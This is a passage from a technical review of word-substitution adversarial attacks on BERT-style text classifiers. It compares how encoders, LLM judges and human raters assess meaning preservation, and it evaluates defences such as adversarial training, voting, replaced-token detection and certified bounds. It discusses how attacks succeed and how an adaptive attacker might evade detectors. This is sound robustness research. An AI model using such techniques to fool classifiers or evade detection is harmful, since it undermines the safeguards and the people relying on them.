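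In a more direct test, Morris made synonym and antonym versions of 1,000 SNLI sentences, replacing between 10% and 50% of the words. He scored each measure by the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen synonym version scores higher than a randomly chosen antonym version. The area was 0.635 for USE and 0.710 for BERTScore, where chance would give 0.5. This ranking is the reverse of the one from the attacks. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better at judging changes of one or two words and USE at judging larger ones.

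BAE's results also suggest that USE scores can be misleading. In attacks on BERT, replacing a word and inserting another next to it gave a higher average USE score than replacement alone on all seven datasets, for example 0.917 compared with 0.871 on MR. But on all three datasets used for human evaluation, people recognised the original sentiment less often when the attack also inserted words, and they found those texts less natural. Garg and Ramakrishnan conclude that this shows the shortcomings of USE for judging whether a text keeps its meaning.

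The simplified encoder suggests an explanation. In a ten-word sentence, replacing one word with an unrelated one gives a cosine of 0.90, and replacing two gives 0.80. Replacing one and inserting one gives 9/√(10 × 11), or 0.86. An attack that inserts a word instead of replacing a second one therefore scores higher, even though the insertion can change the meaning just as much.

### Newer encoders

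Encoders have improved a lot since USE, and several groups have tested the newer ones on small changes in meaning. In their 2023 study, Chiang and colleagues compared 60 encoders on 1,000 sentences from Reddit. They chose the synonyms and antonyms by hand, which took 72 hours, because no program could reliably find words that fit the context. In "How much that boosted my self-esteem", for example, they replaced "boosted" with "increased" for the synonym version and "lowered" for the antonym version.

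An encoder's similarity scores depended mainly on its training data. Negation hardly changed the scores of encoders trained on questions and answers, presumably because a sentence and its negation can both answer the same question. Encoders trained on paraphrases and entailment pairs gave low scores to negations and antonyms, since contradictory pairs in that data serve as examples of dissimilar sentences. A third group was trained on 1.17 billion pairs of all kinds, of which only 0.24% were entailment pairs. Most encoders in this group scored a sentence's negation as more similar to the original than a version with one word replaced by a synonym. General benchmarks don't reveal these differences. Two encoders with almost identical benchmark scores, 81.07 and 81.12, scored negated sentences very differently.

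*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) found the same weakness in later models. Eight of nine encoders placed the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" closer to its negation than to the near-paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and the ninth rated the two equally similar to the headline. On a larger set of such choices, eight recent encoders picked the paraphrase 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing.

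A harder test combined negation with antonyms, so an encoder had to recognise that "not closed" can mean "open". Two older encoders averaged 33.3%, the same as guessing among the three options, and the eight recent ones averaged 58.6%. The best encoder built on a large language model scored 81.8%, but two others of this kind scored only 55.0% and 58.5%.

The vectors seem to contain more information about such differences than cosine similarity captures. Cao gave more weight to the entries that respond to negation, which raised the eight encoders' average on the harder test from 59% to 74% after training on only 200 examples. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) similarly reports that language models distinguish antonyms from synonyms internally, but that cosine similarity doesn't reveal the distinction. A filter for attacks could therefore do better with a trained comparison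 than with cosine similarity, even with the same encoder.

Negation tests are only indirectly relevant to word-level attacks, since TextFooler can't replace "not" and attacks that only replace words can't insert it. Tests with single-word changes are more relevant, and recent encoders do worse on some of them than on negation. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested whether encoders place the translation of an English sentence closer to the original than to a version with one change of meaning. Negation was the easiest change to detect. Antonyms, more general words (such as "bird" for "penguin") and swapped roles (who did what to whom) were all harder. Larger models based on text-generating language models did no better than smaller encoders.

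The altered sentences were generated with the method from *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025). The method turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes one element and generates a new sentence from the result. In that earlier study, two people checked 200 altered sentences and found that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them.

Michail and colleagues also confirm that length matters. Accuracy fell by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs, although only one sentence in each paragraph differed. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an extreme case with one long sentence about university grants. Changing "may" to "may very well" gave a cosine of 0.96, but negating one of the two versions raised it to 0.98. An attack that scores whole 200-word reviews therefore has a weak filter, even with a modern encoder.

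The study covers more than 275 languages, and the encoders did worse in those with less training text. Filters are therefore unlikely to work better outside English, though all the edits were made on the English side.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested two encoders built on large language models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters. Each test item had an original sentence, a paraphrase in different words, and a sentence that shared most of the original's words but meant something else. The encoders almost always succeeded when the third sentence named a different person or thing. They struggled when only an attribute, such as colour or size, or a relation between two things had changed. This weakness matters for attacks on sentiment classifiers because they often replace adjectives.

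### Language models as judges

Sultana and colleagues already use a large language model as the filter in their attack. It scores similarity from 1 to 10, and the result also guides the model that writes the next attempt.

Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, tested how seven language models score the similarity of text pairs from 0 to 100. They changed one sentence of a Wikipedia text by inserting "not", replacing a name, or swapping "and" with "or". All seven models lowered their scores most for negation and least for the swap of "and" and "or", but the scores themselves differed widely between models. For a single sentence and its negation, the average ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are far lower than the cosines that encoders give such pairs, so the language models clearly detect the change.

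A fixed threshold is still risky because the penalty shrinks in longer texts here too. For texts of 15 to 19 sentences with one sentence negated, a threshold of 90 would have accepted 99% of the pairs with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, but only 16% with GPT-4o. The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. Gemma's average score for texts with a negated sentence was 81 with the standard prompt, 91 without its description of what each range of scores means, and 64 with a scale that puts equivalence above shared topic.

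Aksoy and colleagues point out that their negations always contain "not", so a judge's verdict might depend on that word rather than on the meaning of the new sentence. They also didn't test antonyms or wrong-sense synonyms, which matter more for word-level attacks.

*perturber* (2026) presents a service for altering texts without changing their meaning. It used Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether the meaning was preserved, and the model rated it unchanged in 74% of word-level alterations and 100% of formatting changes. Cosine similarity largely agreed with these ratings, but the comparison covered many kinds of alteration, from formatting to added context. A measure could rank these correctly and still miss the difference in meaning between words such as "commend" and "urge".

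## What human readers make of the altered texts

Most papers that introduce an attack also test its output on a few human readers. Jin and colleagues asked two university-educated native English speakers to judge 100 MR sentences and 100 SNLI pairs that TextFooler had altered. The judges classified altered and original texts in shuffled order, and the labels for the two versions agreed in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. They also compared each altered text with its original and rated it similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The ratings averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. Grammar scores fell only slightly, for example from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5 on MR.

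The altered MR sentences had fooled an LSTM, not BERT, but TextFooler changes a similar number of words against both models. A bigger problem is that an average similarity rating of 0.91 could mean that, out of 100 texts, 91 were similar and 9 dissimilar, or that 82 were similar and 18 ambiguous.

*BERT-ATTACK* reports a test with three judges, and Garg and Ramakrishnan had three annotators compare BAE with TextFooler on three sentiment datasets. The table shows how often readers gave a text its official label.

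| Altered by | Dataset | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | IMDB | 91% | 85% |
| BERT-Attack | MNLI | 90% | 70% |
| TextFooler | Three sentiment datasets | 90% to 96% | 79% to 83% |
| BAE, replacing words | The same three | 90% to 96% | 84% to 85% |
| BAE, replacing and inserting | The same three | 90% to 96% | 79% to 84% |

The 20-point drop on MNLI is large. *BERT-ATTACK* explains that the two sentences of a pair often share words, so replacing a shared word makes the pair hard for people to judge. That may well be right, but if so, the classifier's wrong answers on these pairs are weak evidence of a flaw in the classifier.

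The same judges gave altered IMDB reviews an average "semantic" score of 3.9 out of 5, and the originals 4.1. This score probably measures whether a text makes sense. It can't measure how close a text is to its original, because an original compared with itself should get a 5.

Garg and Ramakrishnan also asked annotators to rate how natural each text was, from 1 (certainly altered) to 5 (certainly original), after showing them 50 original texts for orientation. On one dataset, the originals scored 4.26, texts with BAE's replacements 3.91 and texts with TextFooler's 3.17. These readers therefore did notice that BAE's masked language model picks words that suit the sentence.

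### The wording of the question

A judge could call "A kid is running" and "A girl is running" similar without believing that they mean the same thing. Hauser and colleagues suspect that the layout matters too, because someone comparing two long texts that differ in a few words will probably call them similar without looking closely. They therefore think it essential to show readers the passage that changed.

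In a trial run of Hauser and colleagues' own survey, many crowdworkers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added a note explaining that "Today was a good day" and "Today was a bad day" do not mean the same thing. They also included test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who gave strange answers to them.

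*PromptRobust* (2023), a study of altered instructions to large language models, asked five volunteers whether 100 altered prompts were equivalent to the originals. The volunteers judged at least 85% equivalent for each kind of attack, including word-level ones. This high rate is partly a result of stricter attacks, since the study had tuned the settings of each word-level attack to preserve meaning. But the volunteers also judged whole prompts, the format that Hauser argues makes readers lenient.

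### Ratings of single substitutions

Hauser and colleagues collected replacements that four attacks had made against BERT on AG News and Yelp. For each attack, crowdworkers from the United States and the United Kingdom rated 100 pairs of words without context and 100 with context. The pairs with context were two short fragments, shown one above the other with the changed word highlighted. The workers rated how much they agreed that the change preserves the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Ten people rated each pair of words, and five rated each pair of fragments. A replacement passed if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree").

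| Attack | Average without context | Pass without context | Average in context | Pass in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS's results drop the most when readers see the replacements in context, because many are synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word and look reasonable only in isolation. BERT-Attack and BAE do slightly better in context than out of it, as expected, since they choose words to fit the context, but most of their replacements still fail. BAE's result is striking because it has the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four attacks.

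An attack usually changes several words. Hauser and colleagues call a whole attack valid only if every change in it passes, and estimate the share of valid attacks from the ratings of single changes:

P(valid) ≈ p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of single changes that pass. For TextFooler, q is 0.24. Two changes then both pass in 0.24² = 5.8% of cases, three all pass in 1.4%, and four all pass in 0.3%.

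Suppose that out of 100 successful attacks, 10 change one word, 15 change two and 75 change three or more (an invented mix, but close to TextFooler's on Yelp). The expected number of valid attacks is at most 10 × 0.24 + 15 × 0.058 + 75 × 0.014, or about 4. Hauser's estimate from the real counts is also about 4% for TextFooler, slightly lower for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

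The 4% figure is uncertain, partly because the sample is small. If 24 of 100 substitutions pass, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 17% to 33%. With the same invented mix, the share of valid attacks would then lie between about 2% and 8%.

The formula also assumes that the changes in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues admit that they are not, but argue that the estimate is still more likely to be too high than too low, for two reasons. First, readers will probably object to several small changes together even if each is acceptable alone. Second, most of the attacks choose the last replacement for its similarity, so the earlier ones must be worse than average, and a product of unequal probabilities is smaller than a product of equal ones with the same mean.

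The second argument has a gap. In an attack that changes only one word, that word is also the last, so its chance of passing should be above 24%. Single changes contribute more than half of the total in the example above, so the estimate could be too high or too low. Texts may also differ in how easy they are to alter. Suppose replacements pass 48% of the time in half the texts and never in the other half. The average is still 24%, but three changes in one text all pass in 5.5% of cases instead of 1.4%.

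The 4% figure is rough, and 10% would not be surprising. For most attacks to be valid, though, single changes would have to be far better than the crowdworkers judged them to be. If the pass rate for single changes is the same however many changes an attack makes, the share of valid attacks cannot exceed 24%, even if the changes in an attack tend to pass or fail together.

### A survey of nine attacks

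The largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), showed whole texts to 378 people. About half were recruited through a crowdsourcing platform and the rest through channels such as LinkedIn and university networks. Earlier studies of word-level attacks had mostly used fewer than ten people. The survey covered more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words from IMDB, Yelp and the Rotten Tomatoes set of film reviews. Nine attacks from the TextAttack library had altered some of the texts to fool DistilBERT.

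Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time and never two versions of the same text. They labeled each text positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw four more altered texts next to their originals and rated whether the meaning was the same, with 1 for "no", 2 for "somehow", 3 for "almost" and 4 for "yes".

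Readers gave the official label to 88.8% of the original texts but 71.9% of the altered ones. They suspected that a computer was involved in 21.4% of the originals and 60.3% of the altered texts. The results differ a lot between attacks. In the table, FGA is a faster version of the 2018 genetic attack, IGA is an improved version of it, Kuleshov is a greedy attack from the same year, and PSO is the particle swarm attack that uses HowNet.

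| Attack | Source of replacements | Official label | Suspected | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Counter-fitted vectors | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | Counter-fitted vectors | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | Counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
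| PSO | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

For the top four attacks, the difference in accuracy from the original texts is not statistically significant. All four use counter-fitted vectors, so they rarely pick antonyms, which is probably why they seldom turn praise into criticism. For BAE and CLARE, accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

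Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that participants would put 28.1% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. That overstates the damage a little, because readers also disagreed with the official label on 11.2% of the texts that nobody had altered. Suppose readers misjudge 11.2% of all texts, whatever the class, and that a share s of the altered texts has really changed class. They will then give the old label at a rate of

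0.888 × (1 − s) + 0.112 × s

Setting this equal to 0.719 gives s = 22%. The same calculation gives 4% for TextFooler and 43% for BAE and CLARE. It generously assumes that every altered text still has a clear class.

The survey's result for BAE contradicts that of Garg and Ramakrishnan, whose annotators recognised the sentiment of BAE's texts slightly more often than that of TextFooler's. Both results can be right, because the texts differed. The survey used TextAttack's version of BAE, which skips the similarity check on texts shorter than 15 words. Dyrmishi and colleagues also picked texts to cover all levels of alteration, up to 40% of the words, whereas an ordinary run produces a larger share of lightly altered texts. However, they found no relation between the number of changed words and how often readers gave the official label, so heavy alteration can't fully explain the difference.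 Apparently, replacing a single word, such as "fine" with "bad", is enough to change the class, and further changes add little.

### What makes readers suspicious

Participants saw equal numbers of altered and original texts in this part of the survey, so their overall accuracy was about 69%. Morris and colleagues had found almost exactly the same rate for TextFooler with far fewer raters. When participants suspected that a text had been altered, they identified 45% of the altered words. In a separate task, where they knew how many words the attack had changed, they identified 52%.

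Readers suspected 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they called unclear, but only 25.5% of those they called very clear, which was hardly more than the rate for original texts. Unlike the choice of label, suspicion rose with the number of changed words.

Rare words may contribute to readers' suspicion. Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler removed had a median of 4,240 occurrences in the Yelp training data, while the words it inserted had a median of 19. But BERT-Attack's replacements had a median of 3,398, and readers suspected its texts just as often, so common words in the wrong place seem equally noticeable.

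Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers suspected texts with grammar errors less often than texts without, and conclude that grammar doesn't explain suspicion. But the two answers were probably swapped in the analysis. In their questionnaire, they asked whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so a "yes" should mean that it has no errors. Under that interpretation, readers suspected 73% of the ungrammatical texts and 45% of the grammatical ones, as one would expect.

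A separate question avoided this problem by showing readers both versions. They said the attack had added grammar errors in 40.6% of cases, whereas LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts.

The survey covers only the sentiment of short English texts. Readers of a long review might overlook changes that stand out in 30 words.

### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

The two surveys judge TextFooler by different criteria. In one, readers give its texts the original label about as often as they do for unaltered texts. The other implies that only about 4% of its successful attacks preserve the meaning. These results need not conflict, because a text can easily keep its label while its meaning changes.

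In one example from Jin and colleagues, TextFooler changed "place" to "spot" in a film review that reads "like a south of the border melrose place". The change removes the reference to the television series *Melrose Place*, so it fails any strict test of whether the meaning is preserved, but it gives a reader no reason to change the label. In another of their examples, about characters estranged from reality, TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The review is as negative as before. A careful rater might accept "circumstances" and "fully" but object to "engineered", which lacks the scorn of "contrived", and one objection makes the whole attack invalid by Hauser's definition.

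A text usually keeps its sentiment through a lot of clumsy rewording, but entailment is easier to change. In the attack papers' own studies, agreement on the label was lower for SNLI than for MR, and readers' accuracy fell much further on MNLI than on IMDB.

The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues shows the same split between keeping the label and preserving the meaning. Kuleshov's attack keeps the label as well as TextFooler does, but its rating for preserved meaning is 2.09, no better than that of PWWS, which loses the label much more often. TextFooler's rating is 2.47, halfway between "somehow" and "almost". That is clearly less favorable than the 0.91 from the two original judges, and because these readers compared whole texts, it doesn't depend on Hauser's assumption of independence.

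TextFooler's success rate depends on the standard used to decide which attacks count. It fooled BERT on 86.6% of the MR reviews. Multiplying this by the 92% agreement on labels gives about 80%. The figures from Garg and Ramakrishnan, corrected for readers' errors on the original texts, give between 72% and 80%, and those from the 2023 survey give about 84%. If only the attacks that preserve the meaning count, and only 4% of the successful ones do, the rate falls to about 3.5%. These products combine results from different models and datasets, so they give only the order of magnitude, but the gap between 3.5% and the other estimates is too wide to be explained by sampling error.

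The label readers give a text is the right test of whether BERT made a mistake. If readers still call the "melrose spot" review positive, a classifier that labels it negative is wrong, however odd the wording. But Jin and colleagues also require an altered text to keep the original meaning and read naturally, and most of the examples fail that standard.

The 3.5% also does not measure how often BERT can be fooled by changes that preserve the meaning, because TextFooler stops at the first successful attack, whether or not it preserves the meaning. TFAdjusted, which sets stricter limits on replacements, succeeded on 10.6% of MR reviews, and raters on average agreed that its changes preserved the meaning.

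### Similarity scores and human approval

Hauser and colleagues also compared the automatic measures with workers' ratings of the 400 replacements they had seen in context. The chance that a replacement passed rose clearly with the cosine similarity between the original word and its replacement, and also with the USE score. They take this as support for both measures, but Chiang and Lee found that neither reliably distinguishes synonyms in the right sense from synonyms in the wrong sense.

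An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 60 of 100 replacements are unrelated words with cosines around 0.2, and readers reject them all. The other 40 are synonyms with cosines around 0.7, and readers accept only the half that have the right sense. Approval rises from 0% at low similarity to 50% at high similarity, which is a strong correlation. A threshold between 0.2 and 0.7 removes all the unrelated words, but raising it further can't separate the synonyms with the right sense from those with the wrong one, because their scores are the same.

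Hauser's sample has much of this structure. It combines TextFooler, whose replacements are at least near the original in the vector space, with BAE, whose replacements got an average rating of 1.85. A measure can do well on such a mixture just by detecting unrelated words. TextFooler's candidate set already excludes most of these easy cases.

### Human filtering in AdvGLUE

Human readers can also select examples instead of grading attacks. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a test set called AdvGLUE from five tasks of GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They attacked BERT, RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, then filtered the resulting examples in two stages.

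In the first stage, which was automatic, an altered text had to fool all three models, and a word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words. In the second stage, five trained crowdworkers classified each remaining text, which stayed in the set only if at least four of them chose the original label.

Wang and colleagues' own breakdown shows that most of the rejected texts never reached a human. It therefore doesn't support their summary that around 90% of the examples change the meaning or mislead human annotators. The table separates texts rejected before human review from those rejected during it, for the film reviews of SST-2 and for MNLI, with TextBugger's misspellings for comparison.

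| Attack | SST-2: reached the readers | SST-2: readers kept | MNLI: reached the readers | MNLI: readers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 25% | 37% | 11% | 22% |
| BERT-Attack | 21% | 48% | 20% | 20% |
| PSO | 27% | 35% | 19% | 23% |
| TextBugger | 13% | 78% | 20% | 65% |

The "kept" columns give the share kept out of the texts that readers saw. Readers rejected more than half of the word substitutions, but less than 90%. They rejected a far smaller share of the misspellings, presumably because a reader who sees "bybble" knows that the word should be "bubble".

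Still, 37% for TextFooler on sentiment is hard to reconcile with the 85.9% in the 2023 survey. The four-vote rule explains little of the gap. If each reader independently chose the original label 85.9% of the time, at least four of five would do so for about 85% of the texts. The filter for fooling all three models is a more likely cause. If an attack turns a positive sentence into a negative one, all good models should change their answer and the text passes, whereas a text that exploits a quirk of one model doesn't fool the others and is dropped. The filter therefore favours texts whose correct label has changed, so the readers saw more of them than the attack usually produces.

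Many of the rejected texts had no agreed label. On SST-2, 42% of the TextFooler texts that reached the readers were rejected because fewer than four readers agreed on a label, and another 21% because readers settled on a different label from the original. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20 for TextFooler's SST-2 texts before readers filtered them. The same pool of workers reached 0.74 on ordinary SST-2 sentences. These attacks therefore often produce sentences that people no longer know how to classify, and a yes-or-no count of preserved labels does not measure this.

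By the label test, the models' errors on the surviving texts are real mistakes, and other models make many of the same mistakes. On the surviving TextFooler examples, averaged over the tasks, a larger BERT was right 42% of the time and DeBERTa, which nobody had attacked directly, 65%. These rates don't measure how common such texts are, because every text had already fooled three models.

Not all of the surviving texts keep their meaning, either. One reads "What people who you've never met have infected your life the most?", where the original had "influenced". Most readers evidently still judged it a duplicate of another question about influence, so it met the rule for keeping a text.

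### Checks from 2025 and 2026

Recent attack papers still tend to report their own small tests. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which uses a language model to generate altered texts, had people compare 50 pairs from each of two datasets. On one dataset, the altered texts scored 4.11 for naturalness and the originals 3.93. Readers who find the altered version more natural are unlikely to suspect it, but fluent text can depart from the original meaning as easily as clumsy text, so naturalness scores don't measure whether the meaning was preserved.

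The older attacks make the same kinds of error on new material. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) used them on scientific papers to mislead language models that write peer reviews. In a sentence about a model for "implicit relation discovery", TextFooler changed "model" to "paragon", which is absurd but harmless. BERT-Attack changed "implicit" to "explicit". The altered sentence reads well, and only someone who follows the argument would notice that it now describes the opposite method.

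Other groups use a language model to judge the altered texts and then compare its judgments with people's. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) did this for 150 altered inputs to large language models. Two annotators and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite decided whether each input was equivalent in meaning to its original. Cohen's kappa, which is like Fleiss' kappa but for two raters, was 0.63 between the annotators, and 0.68 and 0.64 between the model and each annotator. If two raters each call half of the pairs equivalent, a kappa of 0.63 means they agree on about 82% of the pairs.

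The model's judgments agreed with each annotator's about as well as the two annotators' agreed with each other, which is the most one can expect. The annotators agreed better, at 0.79, on whether an answer contained a hallucination. Equivalence of meaning seems less well defined than hallucination, which limits the precision of any success rate that depends on judging equivalence.

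## Retraining, detection and proofs of robustness

Defending a classifier against word substitution requires deciding which substitutions should not change its prediction. Most defences use the substitutions that a particular attack allows, and so adopt that attack's definition of a synonym.

### Retraining on altered texts

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the classifier on its own training texts, adds the altered texts that fool it to the training data with their original labels, and retrains it. The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack before and after retraining, in each case against the same attack that produced the added texts. The figures for AG News and Yelp are calculated from success rates that Hauser and colleagues report.

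| Experiment | Attack | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | TextFooler | MR | 11.5% | 18.7% |
| Jin and colleagues | TextFooler | SNLI | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| *BERT-ATTACK* | BERT-Attack | MNLI | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Hauser and colleagues | TextFooler | AG News | 14% | 41% |
| Hauser and colleagues | TextFooler | Yelp | 9% | 5% |

Morris and colleagues found no significant change on MR when they added adversarial examples to the training data. From the 9,595 training sentences, TextFooler generated 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted only 825, which is too few to expect much change. They tested each set separately and averaged the results of five training runs.

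This contradicts Jin and colleagues' result for the same attack on the same dataset. Morris and colleagues saw robustness vary considerably between training runs, and even between passes through the data within a run. They suspect that Jin and colleagues trained a single model on each training set and happened to get a robust one. That is plausible, because a rise of 7 points on 1,000 test texts is too large to come from the choice of texts but could come from differences between training runs, which testing more texts doesn't even out.

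The gain on MNLI is twice as large, so it is less likely to be due to luck. The experiment also used a different attack and dataset, and continued training the existing classifier instead of starting again. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell only from 85.1% to 84.6%.

Hauser and colleagues got opposite results on AG News and Yelp using the same procedure. They suggest that Yelp reviews are so easy to attack that the adversarial examples make weak training data. Of the Yelp examples, 26% differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News. Another likely reason is that a fixed set of examples contains only replacements that fooled the old classifier, while TextFooler searches for new ones that fool the retrained classifier. When Hauser and colleagues generated fresh examples throughout training, TextFooler's success rate fell to 34.5% on AG News and 59.5% on Yelp,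 though they had to stop the Yelp run early. The AG News run took 160 hours, compared with 19 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning.

Retraining also assumes that the original labels still apply to the altered sentences. A defender who adds TextFooler's "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" to the training data as a positive review trains the classifier to treat "baffling" as praise. In the experiment on MR, training on TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences, while training on TFAdjusted's slightly raised it.

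### Voting over reworded copies

Hauser and colleagues also built a cheaper defence that doesn't run an attack during training. It has two steps.

The first is data augmentation. For each batch of training texts, they used gradients to find the most important 40% of the words, excluding stop words. They replaced these with words whose counter-fitted vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the original. Like attacks, they favoured distant words, choosing each candidate with probability proportional to 1 minus its cosine. For example, if a word has two candidates with cosines of 0.9 and 0.6, the second is chosen 80% of the time.

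In the second step, when the classifier is in use, the program makes eight copies of the incoming text, replaces 40% of the words in each at random, adds up the scores for each class across the copies, and returns the class with the highest total.

| Defence | AG News: accuracy without attack | AG News: TextFooler's success | Yelp: accuracy without attack | Yelp: TextFooler's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
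| None | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Augmentation | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| Augmentation and voting | 93.8% | 3.9% | 96.6% | 4.4% |
| Voting alone | 87.9% | 10.3% | 94.5% | 6.1% |

They infer that the attacks succeed mainly by giving BERT text unlike its fine-tuning data. Word counts on AG News support this. The words that TextFooler removed had a median of 736 occurrences in the training data, and the words it inserted had a median of 18. The removed words were most typical of the correct class in 67% of cases, and the inserted words in 25%, the rate expected by chance with four classes. TextFooler thus replaces informative words with words from which BERT has learned little about the topic.

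Arguably, a classifier should handle such text too, since people use rare words and machine translation produces odd ones. If readers still recognise a news item as sport, a classifier that calls it science is wrong, whatever the reason. The augmentation results partly support this argument, because BERT learned to handle many of the replacements and lost almost no ordinary accuracy. They also suggest that unfamiliar words aren't the whole explanation, since more than half of the attacks on AG News still succeeded after BERT had trained on similar replacements.

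Hauser and colleagues concede that a text with 40% of its words changed may not be a valid input. They train on such texts because the attacks are allowed to change that many words. Restricting the attacks works better than augmentation. When they made TextFooler compare each version with the original text, its success rate against the undefended BERT fell to 25.0%, and adding augmentation lowered it to 16.1%.

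A more serious weakness of the 3.9% figure is that the attack didn't adapt to the vote. TextFooler searched for texts that fooled the augmented classifier, and only the finished texts went through the voting step. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so many of its texts lie just across the boundary between two classes, where a little random rewording can push them back. A real attacker would query the whole system and keep changing words until the vote came out wrong. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this and expect such an attack to remain difficult, because random answers make it harder to find the important words, but they didn't test it.

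### Detecting replaced words

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect altered texts. RTD-Guard, the detector from Zhu and colleagues, uses the discriminator from the language model ELECTRA. During ELECTRA's pre-training, a small masked language model replaces about 15% of a text's tokens with plausible alternatives, and the discriminator learns to identify which tokens are original.

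RTD-Guard runs the discriminator on an incoming text, masks the five most suspicious tokens, and queries the target model with both versions. It flags the text if the probability of the originally predicted class changes by more than about 0.3. In one AG News item about an e-mail scam, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT's prediction changed from science and technology (97%) to world news (54%). With the suspicious tokens masked, BERT again predicted science and technology, at 96%, so the probability of world news fell by at least 0.50, which is above the threshold.

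The table gives the share of altered AG News items that each of two detectors catches when it may also flag 10% of the unaltered ones. The second detector flags texts with high perplexity under GPT-2.

| Attack | RTD-Guard | GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 97.5% | 69.5% |
| PWWS | 98.1% | 66.2% |
| BAE | 98.1% | 23.0% |
| TFAdjusted | 100% | 31.4% |

The result for TFAdjusted is surprising because people could hardly tell its sentences from real ones. A likely reason is that many of its replacements are wrong word forms, which a discriminator trained on context should detect even where LanguageTool misses them.

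A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for most uses. If 10 of 1,000 incoming texts are attacks, RTD-Guard catches nearly all of them but also flags 99 unaltered texts, so only about one flag in eleven is correct. Its second query prevents some false alarms on texts with unusual vocabulary. In unaltered texts, the most suspicious tokens are typically names and rare words, and masking those seldom changes the classifier's prediction. An earlier detector, GradMask, masks the words that most influence the prediction. In an unaltered review, those words express the opinion, so masking several of them causes many false alarms.

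Zhu and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks either. They assume an attacker who queries the classifier with standard methods and doesn't know about the detector. The discriminator is public, so an attacker could add it as a constraint and keep only replacements that it rates as original. That would probably lower the attack's success rate, as the GPT-2 filter did for TextFooler, but these results don't show by how much.

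### Certificates from interval bounds

A classifier that withstands tests like these might still fail against a better search. A certificate rules this out for a given text, because it is a proof that the classifier gives the correct answer for every version the permitted substitutions can produce. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which such a proof exists.

Checking each version separately is impossible. The IMDB reviews that Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used have a median of 10³¹ permitted versions. Instead, they calculated limits on the network's output with interval bound propagation. For each word, they took the vectors of all permitted substitutes and recorded the lowest value ℓ and the highest value u of every entry, which gives a box around the vectors. They then worked out, layer by layer, the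 lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights a and adds b, its output lies between μ − r and μ + r, where

μ = ½ Σ aⱼ(ℓⱼ + uⱼ) + b and r = ½ Σ |aⱼ|(uⱼ − ℓⱼ)

Suppose "good" has the vector (2, 1) and its permitted substitutes are "great" at (3, 2) and "fine" at (1, 1). The first entry then lies between 1 and 3, and the second between 1 and 2. With weights of 2 and −1 and b = 0, both μ and r are 2.5, so the word contributes between 0 and 5 to the score. If a total above 0 means "positive" and the rest of the review adds 0.5, the total is at least 0.5, so the answer is certified.

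Now suppose the rest of the review adds −0.5. The lower limit on the total is then −0.5, so there is no certificate, although the classifier is robust. The three words actually contribute 3, 4 and 1, so the total never falls below 0.5. The calculated limit is too low because the box includes the corner (1, 2), where no word lies.

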